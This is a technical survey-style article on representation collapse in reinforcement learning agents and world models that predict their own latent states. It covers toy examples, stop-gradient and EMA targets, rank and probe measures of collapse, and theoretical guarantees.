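# Representation collapse in agents and world models that predict their own latent states

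## How an agent predicts its own latent states, and why a constant solves the task

Representation collapse is a failure in which a neural network learns to represent different inputs in the same way, or nearly the same way. Agents that learn by predicting their own internal states are especially prone to it, because a state that never changes is trivial to predict.

Most of these agents belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training aims to find a policy that maximizes total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Echchahed and Castro (2025) point out in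 *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents rarely observe the full state. For instance, a single frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is moving, so many agents use the last few frames together.

Two networks do the work that matters here. The encoder f turns an observation o (or a history of observations) into a latent state z = f(o), a vector of some tens or hundreds of numbers. The predictor g takes the latent state and the action a and outputs a guess at the next latent state. Once the agent has acted and received the next observation o′, the encoder computes the actual next latent state, f(o′). Self-prediction trains both networks to bring the guess and the outcome together, most simply by minimizing the squared error

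L = average of ‖ g(f(o), a) − f(o′) ‖²

where the bars stand for the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the vector, and the average runs over recorded steps. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use this loss to train a model of the environment from raw images. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version with a fixed policy, in which the action drops out of the formula. In both, f occurs twice. The network under training also produces the target for its own predictions.

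### Why not predict pixels

The alternative to latent prediction is to predict the next observation itself. When observations are images, the loss is computed over pixels, most of which have little bearing on what the agent should do. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, which needs the positions and speeds of the other vehicles but not the colour of the buildings or the type of roadside tree. A network that has to reproduce the whole image uses capacity on these visible but irrelevant details, which latent prediction lets the encoder leave out.

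Experiments support this. *iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2024) found that reconstructing observations slowed learning in simulated control tasks, and that on one hard task, making a simulated dog run, it could prevent the agent from learning at all. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. As the noise grew, the performance of agents that predicted observations fell much faster than that of agents that predicted latent states. But on 20 small grid-world tasks with clean observations and rare rewards, the same paper found that predicting observations worked better.

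The trouble is that the self-prediction loss does not distinguish trees from traffic. It can fall to zero when the encoder leaves out both.

### A world with two states

A very small example shows how. Take a world with two states, A and B, and no choice of action. At each step the world switches to the other state with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. Its transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, is one that Tang and colleagues use to study how self-prediction learns:

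| | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| from B | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Let the encoder give A the latent value +c and B the value −c, and let the predictor multiply the current value by some number p. From A, the prediction is pc. The next value is −c nine times in ten and +c one time in ten, so the expected squared error is

0.9(pc + c)² + 0.1(pc − c)² = c²(p² + 1.6p + 1).

This is smallest at p = −0.8, where it equals 0.36c². By symmetry the result from B is the same.

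The encoder separates the two states perfectly and the predictor is the best linear one, so the remaining loss of 0.36c² comes from the randomness of the world. But the encoder also sets c, so it can lower the loss by shrinking c. Reducing c from 1 to 0.01 cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.000036 without any gain in knowledge of the world. The predictor's coefficient stays at −0.8, and the error stays at 36 percent of the variance of the latent values. At c = 0 the loss is zero, and A and B have the same latent value.

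The values don't have to shrink either. If both states have the value 5 and p = 1, the predictor maps 5 to 5, which is always right. *SJEPA* (2026) states the general result that if the encoder can output a constant and the predictor can map that constant to itself, the latent prediction error can be zero whatever the environment does.

Randomness in the world makes the constant encoder strictly better than the informative one. If the world switched every time, p = −1 would predict perfectly at any c, and both encoders would have zero loss. With a one-in-ten chance of not switching, the informative encoder has a loss of 0.36c², while the constant encoder's loss is still zero.

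Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If c is the encoder's only weight and the predictor stays at its best value, the slope of the loss is 0.72c, so every step makes c smaller. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies c by 0.928, and c halves within ten steps. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) describes the same pressure in world models that learn from images, where squared prediction error "still rewards shrinking the latent scale". Some agents avoid this shrinkage by comparing only the directions of the predicted and actual vectors, not their lengths. But an encoder that points every latent state in the same direction is then a perfect solution.

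The effect also appears at full scale. LeWorldModel normally trains with a second loss term that keeps latent states spread out. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that removing this term cut the prediction error by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths, while the success rate of planning fell on all four tasks. Most of those success rates come from a single run of 50 episodes, so their exact values are uncertain.

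Temporal-difference (TD) learning also uses the agent's own output as part of its target, but the target includes a reward from the environment. The agent estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and the target is the immediate reward plus the agent's discounted estimate for the next state. A constant estimate cannot match these targets unless the expected reward is the same in every state. The self-prediction loss has no reward term to rule out a constant solution, and Tang and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both identify this as the difference between the two methods.

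### Stop-gradient and EMA targets

The encoder appears twice in the loss, so training can reduce the error either by improving the latent state the predictor starts from or by making the target easier to predict. When gradients flow through both occurrences, practitioners call the target an online target. In the example above, c shrank because the target was online.

Stop-gradient treats the target f(o′) as fixed while computing the update. The encoder still changes, but only to make the current latent state more useful for prediction. The next update recomputes the target with the new weights, so the target changes over time, but the gradient never adjusts it to reduce the error.

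An EMA target comes from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the trained encoder's past weights. If θ stands for the trained weights and θ̄ for the copy's, the update after each training step is

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

and no gradient reaches the copy. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, set τ to 0.99 when they trained without random alterations of the images, so the copy moved one percent of the way towards the current weights at each step. With such alterations they set τ to 0, which reduces the method to plain stop-gradient.

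Stop-gradient and EMA targets don't remove the constant solution. A constant encoder has zero loss with an online target, with stop-gradient and, once the copy has caught up, with an EMA target. The two methods change the path that training takes, and Tang and colleagues proved for an idealized case that this can be enough to prevent the shrinking.

### Complete, dimensional and selective collapse

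The two-state world ends in complete collapse, where the encoder gives every observation the same latent state. Scannell and colleagues define complete collapse as f(o) = c for all observations o. In practice, the latent states may be nearly identical rather than exactly equal.

In dimensional collapse, which is less drastic, latent states still vary, but in far fewer directions than the latent space has. If every latent state is a multiple of one fixed vector of 50 numbers, the encoder is using one direction out of 50. The name comes from Hua and colleagues. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) reports the problem in an image network where it was not expected, because training explicitly pushes the vectors of different images apart. Each image got a vector of 128 numbers, yet a number of the 128 directions showed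 practically no variation across the images. This kind of collapse comes in degrees, as *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) argues against earlier work that treated it as all or nothing.

Whether dimensional collapse does harm depends on the task. The two-state world needs only one dimension, so an encoder with 50 loses nothing by using just one. Part of an encoder's purpose is to compress its input anyway. Scannell and colleagues found that dimensional collapse was often harmless in their control tasks but could prevent learning in some of the more complex ones.

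In selective collapse, the latent states vary widely but omit particular facts needed for control or safety. Suppose an agent sees a lamp that strictly alternates between on and off, and a coin that someone flips at every step. An encoder that records only the lamp, as +1 and −1, reaches zero loss, and its latent values are well spread out. Recording the coin in a second number would add error, since the next flip is unpredictable. If the agent's reward depends on reacting to the coin, this encoder is useless, but neither its prediction error nor the spread of its latent values reveals the problem.

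Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, proved a version of this for control. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a model that predicts the latent state of a future or hidden input instead of its pixels. They consider linear systems with one part that settles by itself and another that moves further and further from balance unless a controller corrects it, as a tipping pole does. They construct an encoder that records only the part that settles, rescaled so that the latent states have equal spread in all directions. This encoder allows perfect prediction and also satisfies a training term that requires equal spread. No controller that uses only these latent states can keep the system stable, because they omit the part that needs correcting. The proof shows that training can end with such an encoder,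 but not how often it does. In two small linear examples, one of them a simplified cart with a pole, models trained this way led to controllers that failed.

### Three uses and four views

Agents use self-prediction in three ways. Schwarzer and colleagues add it to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss as an auxiliary loss, to give the policy better latent states. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, their agent had a median score of 0.415, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. This was 55 percent higher than the best earlier method. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, use the prediction error as a curiosity reward, which leads the agent to explore what it can't yet predict. Maes and colleagues use the encoder and predictor for planning, as a world model (a learned model of how the environment responds to actions). Their planner encodes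 the current image and an image of the goal, runs the predictor forward under many candidate sequences of actions, and picks a sequence that ends close to the goal in latent space.

With a constant encoder, the policy receives the same input in every situation, the curiosity reward is zero everywhere, and every plan appears to end exactly at the goal.

Some world models avoid the constant solution by using a frozen encoder from an earlier vision project. For models that train the encoder and predictor together, the literature offers four views on what keeps latent states informative. Tang and colleagues argue that training avoids the constant solution when it uses stop-gradient and the predictor learns faster than the encoder. Others require latent states to predict rewards, values or observations, which a constant cannot do, and Ni and colleagues include such a requirement in their definition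 of a self-predictive representation. Maes and colleagues add an anti-collapse regularizer, a loss that penalizes latent states for being too alike or too correlated. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) develops the fourth view, that latent states should retain enough information to recover the actions the agent took.

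## How collapse is measured

Checking whether any of these views keeps latent states informative requires a measurement other than the prediction loss, because the encoder can lower that loss just by shrinking its latent states, as in the two-state world. Differences in scale also make it hard to compare the losses of two trained models. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) points out that each model has its own latent coordinates, so losses from two models do not measure the same physical error. In its experiments, the run with the lowest loss was not consistently the best planner.

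Dividing the error by the variance of the latent states removes the effect of scale. But the ratio is undefined for a constant encoder, because both the error and the variance are zero. For the encoder that records the lamp and ignores the coin, the ratio is zero.

Prediction errors on mismatched pairs reveal more about collapse than errors on matched pairs do. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) describes collapse as a state in which the error is low for all inputs, whether or not they belong together. In a healthy model, a prediction should lie close to the actual next latent state and far from the latent states of unrelated moments. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on LeWorldModel. They scored random plans by their latent distance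 to the goal. With the normal model, the worst plan's score was 3 to 30 times the best plan's. Without the anti-collapse regularizer, the ratio was about 1.005, so the scores gave the planner almost no basis for choosing between plans.

### Variance and covariance

Most other measures start from a table Z of latent states, with one row for each of N observations and one column for each of the d numbers in a latent state. The simplest is the variance of each column. If all d variances are zero, the encoder has collapsed completely.

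Variance per dimension misses dimensional collapse. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, and the encoder writes the same value, with variance 1, into both. Neither column looks collapsed, yet the latent states use only one direction. The covariance matrix shows the copying:

C = (Z − Z̄)ᵀ(Z − Z̄) / (N − 1)

where Z̄ holds the column means. The diagonal entries of C are the variances, and the other entries measure how far two columns vary together. In this example all four entries are 1. The eigenvalues of C, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on from the largest down, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Here they are 2 and 0, because all the variation lies along the line where the two numbers are equal. The list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum.

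For planners that compare latent states by distance, the spectrum determines how much each direction contributes to that distance on average. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) shows that direction j contributes an average of 2λⱼ to the squared distance between two independently drawn latent states. A direction with one percent of the variance therefore contributes one percent of the average squared distance.

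Centring the latent states, by subtracting the mean of each dimension, reveals collapse that uncentred measures can miss. If every latent state is (3, 4), each vector has length 5 and the uncentred table has rank 1, so neither value shows that the states are identical. After centring, every entry is zero, so the rank and variance are also zero.

### Counting directions

Long spectra are hard to compare across models, so researchers reduce each one to a single number. They usually start from the singular values σᵢ of the centred table, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues (σᵢ² = (N − 1)λᵢ). Each singular value's share of the total is pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ. The table below shows four measures for a made-up spectrum with shares 0.97, 0.012, 0.010 and 0.008.

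| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | number of σᵢ above a small tolerance | 4 |
| srank at 99% | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.99 | 3 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.00 |

Numerical rank counts every direction that differs from zero by more than rounding error. Ni and colleagues used it to compare prediction targets, on batches of 512 inputs with 50 latent dimensions. A rank far below 50 is strong evidence of collapse, but full rank is only weak evidence against it, because a direction with a share of 0.008 counts as much as one with 0.97. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the term soft collapse for latent states that are formally full-rank but effectively low-dimensional.

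The thresholded rank srank, common in reinforcement learning, discards the weakest directions. In the example, srank is 3 at a threshold of 99 percent, because the first two shares add up to 0.982 and the first three to 0.992. At 95 percent it would be 1.

Effective rank, introduced by Roy and Vetterli, has no threshold. It treats each singular value's share of their sum as a probability, computes the entropy of these shares (here 0.167) and takes the exponential. If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is exactly k. A value of 1.18 therefore means the latent states spread only slightly beyond a single line. The participation ratio also equals k in that case, but it uses squared singular values, so weak directions count for even less. Its value here is 1.0007.

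Some of the disagreement in the table comes only from whether the singular values are squared. For the same latent states, computing the shares from variances instead of singular values lowers srank from 3 to 1 and effective rank from 1.18 to 1.003. A reported rank is hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it used.

Centring can also change whether a representation looks collapsed. Suppose the table was not centred, and the 0.97 share came entirely from the mean, which was at right angles to all the variation. Centring would remove that share, and the other three would be rescaled to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, giving an effective rank of 2.96 out of a possible 3.

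Shrinking every latent state to 0.01 of its size changes none of the four numbers, because the shares stay the same and common software sets the tolerance for numerical rank in proportion to the largest singular value. A check for collapse therefore needs the total variance as well as a rank. There is also no standard value below which a model counts as collapsed. The runs in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* had effective ranks between 74 and 111 out of 192.

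### Small samples and changing data

A batch of N latent states can vary in at most N − 1 directions. LeWorldModel has 192 latent dimensions and trains on batches of 128 clips, so latent states taken from one frame per clip have a rank of at most 127. Small batches also make an even spectrum look uneven, because chance correlations make the sample vary more in some directions than in others. If the true distribution is Gaussian with equal spread in d directions, the participation ratio of a random sample is about dN/(d + N). For d = 192, that is about 77 with 128 samples and 175 with 1,920. Consecutive frames are nearly alike, so a sample containing them tends to have a lower ratio than the same number of independent frames.

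In reinforcement learning, the data also change during training, which can change the rank of an agent's recent latent states even if the encoder is no better or worse. The rank can fall when an agent learns to walk straight to the goal and stops visiting most of a maze, and it can rise when the agent discovers a new room. Measuring every checkpoint on the same fixed set of observations separates changes in the encoder from changes in the data, but it doesn't detect collapse in situations outside that set.

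Normalization layers can also distort measurements. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retrained LeWorldModel on a simple navigation task and found that one such layer had inflated the validation loss by a factor of up to 300 because its stored variance was far too small for the network's current outputs. Variances and ranks computed after such a layer can be distorted in the same way.

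### Probes

The spectrum shows how much latent states vary but not what that variation represents, so it can miss selective collapse. To find out what a latent state contains, researchers freeze the encoder and train a small model, called a probe, to recover a known quantity, such as an object's position, from the latent state. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the mean. It should be computed on data the probe was not trained on.

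Wang and colleagues fitted linear probes on a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. With the normal LeWorldModel, the probe for the physical state had an R² of 0.90. Without the regularizer, R² fell to −6.14, meaning the probe's mean squared error was about seven times the variance of the physical state. Terver and colleagues saw a similar failure in ten-class image recognition, where one bad setting of the regularizer reduced accuracy from about 90 percent to 10 percent, the level of guessing.

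Probes can also reveal that a particular fact is missing, if someone tests for it. Hu and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on a task in which a robot gripper moves a cube. The cube's three coordinates had R² values of about 0.99, but the cosine and sine of the gripper's rotation had values of 0.76 and −0.26. The average over all nine variables was 0.81, which would have hidden the gap. A version of the model trained with knowledge of the physical state scored 0.99 on both the cosine and the sine, so the images did contain the rotation.

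Testing for velocity takes more care, because a probe given the latent state of a single image can usually predict velocity only from quantities correlated with it, such as position. A fair test gives the probe two consecutive latent states or uses an encoder that takes several frames.

When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear model can't read. Larger probes can help, but they have their own training problems. Hu and colleagues also tried a small neural network, which can represent nearly everything a linear probe can. It generally scored lower than the linear probe because they stopped its training after 30 passes through the data.

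A successful probe doesn't prove that the agent can use the information. Hu and colleagues construct a case in which a linear probe recovers the physical state perfectly, even though the state lies in directions with a small standard deviation α. The probe divides by α, but a planner that measures plain distance does not. With 192 latent dimensions, two of them holding the state, and α = 0.1, their formula gives a correlation of 0.001 between latent distances and physical distances. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in practice, where the directions that encoded position made up less than 1 percent of the final latent error but carried most of the information needed for control.

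The data also limit what a probe's score can show. If the agent always stands next to the block in the recordings, a probe can infer the block's position from the agent's. Singh's position probe had an R² of 0.99 through three training runs whose planning tests went worse than random. Those tests had used a debugging version of the environment. Its images looked almost identical to the real ones, but were 25 times farther from the training images than the training images were from each other. Probe scores also depend on the scoring procedure. In Singh's training logs, the scores for a set of encoders ranged from 0.93 to 0.997, but they differed by only 0.0006 when he tested all the encoders in the same way.

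### Which measures predict control

Ideally, a measure of collapse would show whether an agent will be able to act well before it receives any reward. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) showed that effective rank can serve a similar purpose in image recognition. Over hundreds of training runs, choosing settings by effective rank worked nearly as well as choosing them with labelled data.

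That result may not carry over to planning. Hu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel with an extra loss that makes latent distances follow physical distances. On most of their five tasks, this concentrated the variance in fewer directions, which generally lowers effective rank. But average planning success rose on all five tasks with both search methods they tried, such as from 82.5 to 92.7 percent on a two-room navigation task. A higher rank is useful evidence against collapse, but these results are not a reason to maximize it.

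Probe scores can probably distinguish bad models from good ones, but they are not reliable for ranking good models. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) compared six methods at eight levels of visual distraction and found an average correlation of 0.89 between probe scores and planning success. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of LeWorldModel that had not collapsed. Their probe scores differed by at most 0.03, while success on the block-pushing task ranged from 49 to 93 percent. Each version had only one training run, so some of that range may be due to chance. The two results probably differ because distraction damages both the stored information and the planning, whereas all four of Wang's models had kept the information.

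Hu and colleagues tested this more directly by training a model to make the physical state easy to read out. Planning improved in seven of ten comparisons, did not change in one, and got worse in two.

Measures that involve the planner do somewhat better. Wang and colleagues drew 64 random action sequences for each of 30 start-goal pairs, then ranked them by latent distance to the goal and by real distance in the simulator. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for the standard model and 0.41 to 0.42 for the three better ones. Among those three, however, a higher correlation did not mean a higher success rate, since the model with 0.42 succeeded 64 percent of the time and one with 0.41 succeeded 93 percent of the time.

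Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, compute a score by multiplying three quantities: how accurate the model's predictions are relative to the precision the task requires, how many distinguishable futures the actions can produce, and how rarely a search finds an action that the model wrongly prefers to the expert's. On checkpoints from 33 training runs not used to tune the score, its rank correlation with success across three tasks was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for probes. On four other kinds of world model, the correlations were 0.75 for the score and 0.32 for probes. The score needs expert actions and a definition of success, but no reward. On a cube-moving task, its correlation with success was slightly negative. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the grip, because the robot either grasps the cube or doesn't, and none of the three quantities measures that.

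## The view that the training procedure prevents collapse

A constant encoder makes the prediction loss zero. But training starts with random weights, which give different observations different latent states, and changes those weights in small steps. If none of these steps leads towards a constant encoder, the loss needs no extra term to rule it out.

*Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues, 2020) proposed this explanation for an agent called PBL. One of its networks summarizes the agent's history and another encodes single observations. PBL is trained to predict the encodings of observations up to 20 steps ahead from the summary, and to predict the summary at each moment from the encoding of that moment's observation. No gradient passes into either target. Both networks start out random, so each can predict the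 other's outputs only by distinguishing between situations. Guo and colleagues suspected that this drives both networks away from constant outputs.

To test the idea, they gave the summary a second target, the output of a fixed random network, which a constant summary could not predict. If PBL had been close to collapse, this should have helped. But the agent performed identically with and without the second target on DMLab-30, a set of 30 navigation and puzzle tasks in a 3D world. However, the summary also learned from rewards, so the test doesn't show that the prediction updates were enough on their own to prevent collapse.

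### How SPR works

SPR (Self-Predictive Representations), the auxiliary loss that Schwarzer and colleagues added to an Atari agent, needs only one encoder and an exponential moving average (EMA) copy of it. The agent draws short sequences from its stored experience, shifts each image by up to four pixels and slightly changes its brightness. The encoder turns the first observation into a latent state. The predictor uses this state and the action taken to predict the next latent state, then repeats the step with its own prediction and the next action until it has predicted five steps ahead. The EMA copy encodes the observations that actually followed.

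SPR does not compare these latent states directly. An extra layer called a projection head first maps the guesses and the targets to smaller vectors, with an EMA copy of the layer handling the targets. A further layer, the prediction head, transforms only the guesses. The loss is then

L = −Σₖ cos(ŷₖ, ỹₖ)

where ŷₖ is the transformed guess for step k, ỹₖ is the projected target, and the sum runs over the five steps. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The agent adds twice this loss to its usual value-learning loss, and both losses train the encoder.

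Constant latent states would minimize this loss, yet the agent outscored a human player on seven of the 26 games. Self-prediction accounted for only part of its lead over earlier methods. Without self-prediction, but with the same settings and image alterations, the agent had a median score of 0.346, compared with 0.268 for the best earlier method.

Schwarzer and colleagues also changed one part of SPR at a time. All the agents below trained with altered images. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a human player.

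| Version of the agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.415 | 0.704 |
| No self-prediction | 0.346 | 0.480 |
| Online target instead of stop-gradient | 0.278 | 0.515 |
| Prediction one step ahead instead of five | 0.301 | 0.570 |
| No projection or prediction head | 0.171 | 0.437 |
| Added loss that spreads the vectors out | 0.176 | 0.422 |
| Squared error instead of cosine | 0.040 | 0.047 |

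An online target removed most of the benefit of self-prediction. With image alterations, the median score fell below that of the agent without self-prediction, while the mean stayed slightly above it. The median depends on a handful of games, as Schwarzer and colleagues warn. Without image alterations, the medians were 0.307 for SPR, 0.208 with an online target and 0.204 without self-prediction. The researchers attribute the drop to collapse, but they inferred this from the scores. An agent with a constant encoder could hardly have played this well, so partial collapse is more likely.

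Adding a loss that pushes SPR's vectors apart lowered its score, which also supports the view that the training procedure is enough to prevent collapse. If SPR had been losing information through collapse, the added loss should have raised the score.

The squared-error result is harder to reconcile with this view. Schwarzer and colleagues changed only the form of the loss, yet the agent barely learned. They again attribute the failure to collapse, but PBL used a squared error without this problem. One possible alternative is that the squared error, which has no upper limit, overwhelmed the value-learning loss.

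Learning from rewards may also help prevent collapse. SPR took its EMA target and prediction head from BYOL, a method for learning from images without labels. BYOL learns very poor representations if its target network is an exact copy of the current encoder (τ = 0). SPR did best with that setting when it used altered images, and it did not fail to train at any of nine values of τ between 0 and 0.999. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that SPR differs from BYOL because the gradient of its value-learning loss discourages collapse. If they are right, SPR's success is only partly due to the way it trains on its prediction loss, and testing that procedure alone requires an encoder that never learns from rewards.

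### Why stop-gradient keeps latent states apart

Tang and colleagues analysed such an encoder mathematically. The two-state world, with its latent values c and −c and its predictor coefficient p, shows the main idea. An online target made c shrink even with the best predictor, p = −0.8. With stop-gradient, the target keeps a fixed value c̄ during each update, and the loss is

0.9(pc + c̄)² + 0.1(pc − c̄)² = p²c² + 1.6pcc̄ + c̄².

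The slope of the loss with respect to c, evaluated at c̄ = c, is 2pc(p + 0.8). This is zero at p = −0.8, so c doesn't change. The remaining error comes from the world's randomness, and changing the current latent value can't reduce it.

The general result needs several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and the policy is fixed, so the transition probabilities never change.
- The encoder is a table Φ with one row of k numbers for each state, and training can adjust every entry freely.
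- The predictor is linear, and at every moment it is the best linear predictor for the current encoder.
- The target has a stop-gradient.
- Training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps.
- No other loss, such as a reward loss, changes the encoder.

Let x be a vector with a 1 in the position of the current state and zeros elsewhere. The latent state is z = Φᵀx. If z′ is the next latent state and P is the predictor's matrix, the prediction error is e = Pᵀz − z′, and the loss is E‖e‖², where E is the average over transitions.

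Since P is the best linear predictor, changing it slightly cannot lower the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

E[z eᵀ] = 0.

The prediction error is uncorrelated with the predictor's input. If any correlation remained, a linear predictor could use it to reduce the error.

With z′ fixed by stop-gradient, the encoder's rate of change is

dΦ/dt = −2 E[x eᵀ] Pᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by Φᵀ turns x into z, and the uncorrelated error makes the result zero:

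Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −2 E[z eᵀ] Pᵀ = 0.

By the product rule, the rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is this expression plus its transpose. Both are zero, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant throughout training.

Each column of Φ lists the values of one latent number across all states. ΦᵀΦ is the second-moment matrix of the latent states. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the columns, and its other entries are the dot products of pairs of columns. When ΦᵀΦ stays constant, the columns keep their lengths and the angles between them. Training can only rotate them together, so two columns that start out different can never become the same.

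In the same algebra, an online target adds a term from z′ to the gradient, and the rate of change of ΦᵀΦ becomes −4 E[e eᵀ]. The latent states therefore shrink as long as any prediction error remains, and they shrink fastest in the directions that are hardest to predict.

The proof also works for other losses, because it depends only on how the encoder and predictor combine to make a prediction. Tang and colleagues extend it to absolute error and to a cosine loss with a small constant added to the denominator. This cosine loss is close to the one SPR uses.

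### Limits of the guarantee

Tang and colleagues call ΦᵀΦ a covariance matrix, but it is not centred, so keeping it constant does not rule out collapse when the latent state is a single number. For example, consider a world with two states, A and B, that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The encoder initially gives A the value 1 and B the value 0. Training keeps the sum of the squared values at 1, as the theorem requires, but gradually moves both values to about 0.71. At that point the representation has collapsed completely and the loss is zero.

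An encoder that starts with two or more independent columns can't collapse to a constant during training, because a constant encoder's second-moment matrix has rank 1 and training cannot reduce a higher rank to 1. If the encoder has k independent columns, at most one direction can become constant.

ΦᵀΦ also weights every state equally, however rarely the agent visits it. A covariance matrix computed from the agent's experience gives more weight to frequently visited states, so the measured variance can fall while ΦᵀΦ stays the same. The theorem guarantees only that the table keeps the spread of its random initial values, so the latent states may not represent anything useful. What they represent depends on the eigenvectors of the transition matrix.

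The assumptions about the predictor and the step size never hold exactly in practice, so Tang and colleagues tested what happens without them. They generated 100 random decision processes, each with 20 states, and trained encoders with two features. The two feature vectors started at right angles, which is a cosine similarity of 0. A similarity near 1 would mean that the features had become nearly the same. With the best predictor, stop-gradient and a small step size of 0.001, the similarity stayed close to 0. It rose when they let the gradient flow through the target, and also when they kept stop-gradient but added random noise to the predictor at each step. Adding more noise increased the similarity further.

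In the two-state world, noise in the predictor also makes the latent values shrink. The slope 2pc(p + 0.8) is negative when p lies between −0.8 and 0, so c grows, and positive when p is below −0.8, so c shrinks. If p varies randomly around −0.8 with variance σ², the average slope is 2σ²c, so the shrinking outweighs the growth. Cosine similarity would not show the shrinkage because it ignores the length of the columns.

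Larger steps cause a different problem. A step of size η in the direction G adds η²GᵀG to ΦᵀΦ, which cannot shrink the latent states but can stretch them much more in some directions than in others. Tang and colleagues found that the two columns became more alike as they raised the step size from 0.01 to 10, although the features still captured some of the structure of the transition matrix.

Real agents can only approximate the best predictor. Tang and colleagues argue that these agents may come close enough, because the predictor is usually a smaller network than the encoder and can learn faster. They also cite earlier work on images that found near-optimal predictors important.

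### Actions, histories and larger networks

Ni and colleagues extended the theorem to settings closer to those of real agents. Their encoder is a linear function of the last few observations and actions, and the predictor also receives the current action. The part of the predictor that acts on the latent state must still be optimal, and there is still no reward loss. Under these conditions, the second-moment matrix of the encoder's weights stays constant with either plain stop-gradient or an EMA target.

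The proof also holds for an EMA target because it doesn't depend on how z′ is produced. For any target that passes no gradient to the encoder, the error of the best linear predictor is uncorrelated with the predictor's input. Even a target of random noise would leave the second-moment matrix unchanged, though the encoder would learn nothing from it.

Ni and colleagues also proved that correct predictions are stable only with stop-gradient. Once the predictor correctly predicts the average next latent state, the stop-gradient update is zero. With an online target in a random environment, the encoder can keep changing after that point, as c does in the two-state world. They checked the theorem on two small tasks, one with only partial observations. Over 100 runs with two latent dimensions, the cosine similarity between the encoder's columns stayed several orders of magnitude lower with stop-gradient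 or EMA targets than with online targets.

They then tested neural networks that also learned from rewards. On robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the encoders started with the full numerical rank of 50. With online targets and a squared loss, the rank collapsed to a low value, and the agents earned less reward. The collapse was worse on robots with more observation dimensions. With plain stop-gradient or EMA targets, the encoders lost less rank and the agents did better. These results support the view beyond the linear case, although a milder collapse could have occurred without lowering the numerical rank.

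The results were less clear-cut on the 20 MiniGrid tasks, which are grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. A recurrent network encoded the agent's history, and the maximum rank was 128. On average, EMA targets preserved the rank, plain stop-gradient targets (which Ni and colleagues call detached) lost some of it, and online targets lost more. The theorem does not explain why detached targets did worse than EMA targets, since its guarantee is the same for both.

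Value learning may be part of the reason. An agent without self-prediction also lost rank on these tasks, which Ni and colleagues had expected because rewards were so rare. A detached target may be too weak to counteract this loss. Another possibility is that an EMA target changes more slowly, so the predictor has more time to approach its optimum. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that the choice of target can matter in ways that the linear theory doesn't account for.

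### Early collapse with an EMA target

An EMA target can also contribute to collapse. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* (2026) describes an early phase of training in which the prediction loss falls quickly while the latent states remain useless for other tasks. It attributes this to an EMA copy that stays too close to the encoder, so the model can predict the target without learning meaningful structure from the data. The phase lasted thousands of steps on both image and time-series sensor data.

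The paper derives an upper bound in which the risk of collapse depends on how the moving average updates and on which parts of the input the model has to predict. The collapse is temporary, but some settings prolong it. It ends only if the encoder changes faster than the moving average can smooth out its changes.

This finding is consistent with the theorem, which assumes an optimal predictor from the start, whereas a real model's predictor begins with random weights and needs time to learn. The paper also identifies the early phase by how poorly the latent states work for their intended use, and even the theorem's ideal encoder starts with random latent states that are well spread but not yet useful. The finding does weaken the practical case for relying on the training procedure alone, because it means an EMA target needs suitable settings to work well.

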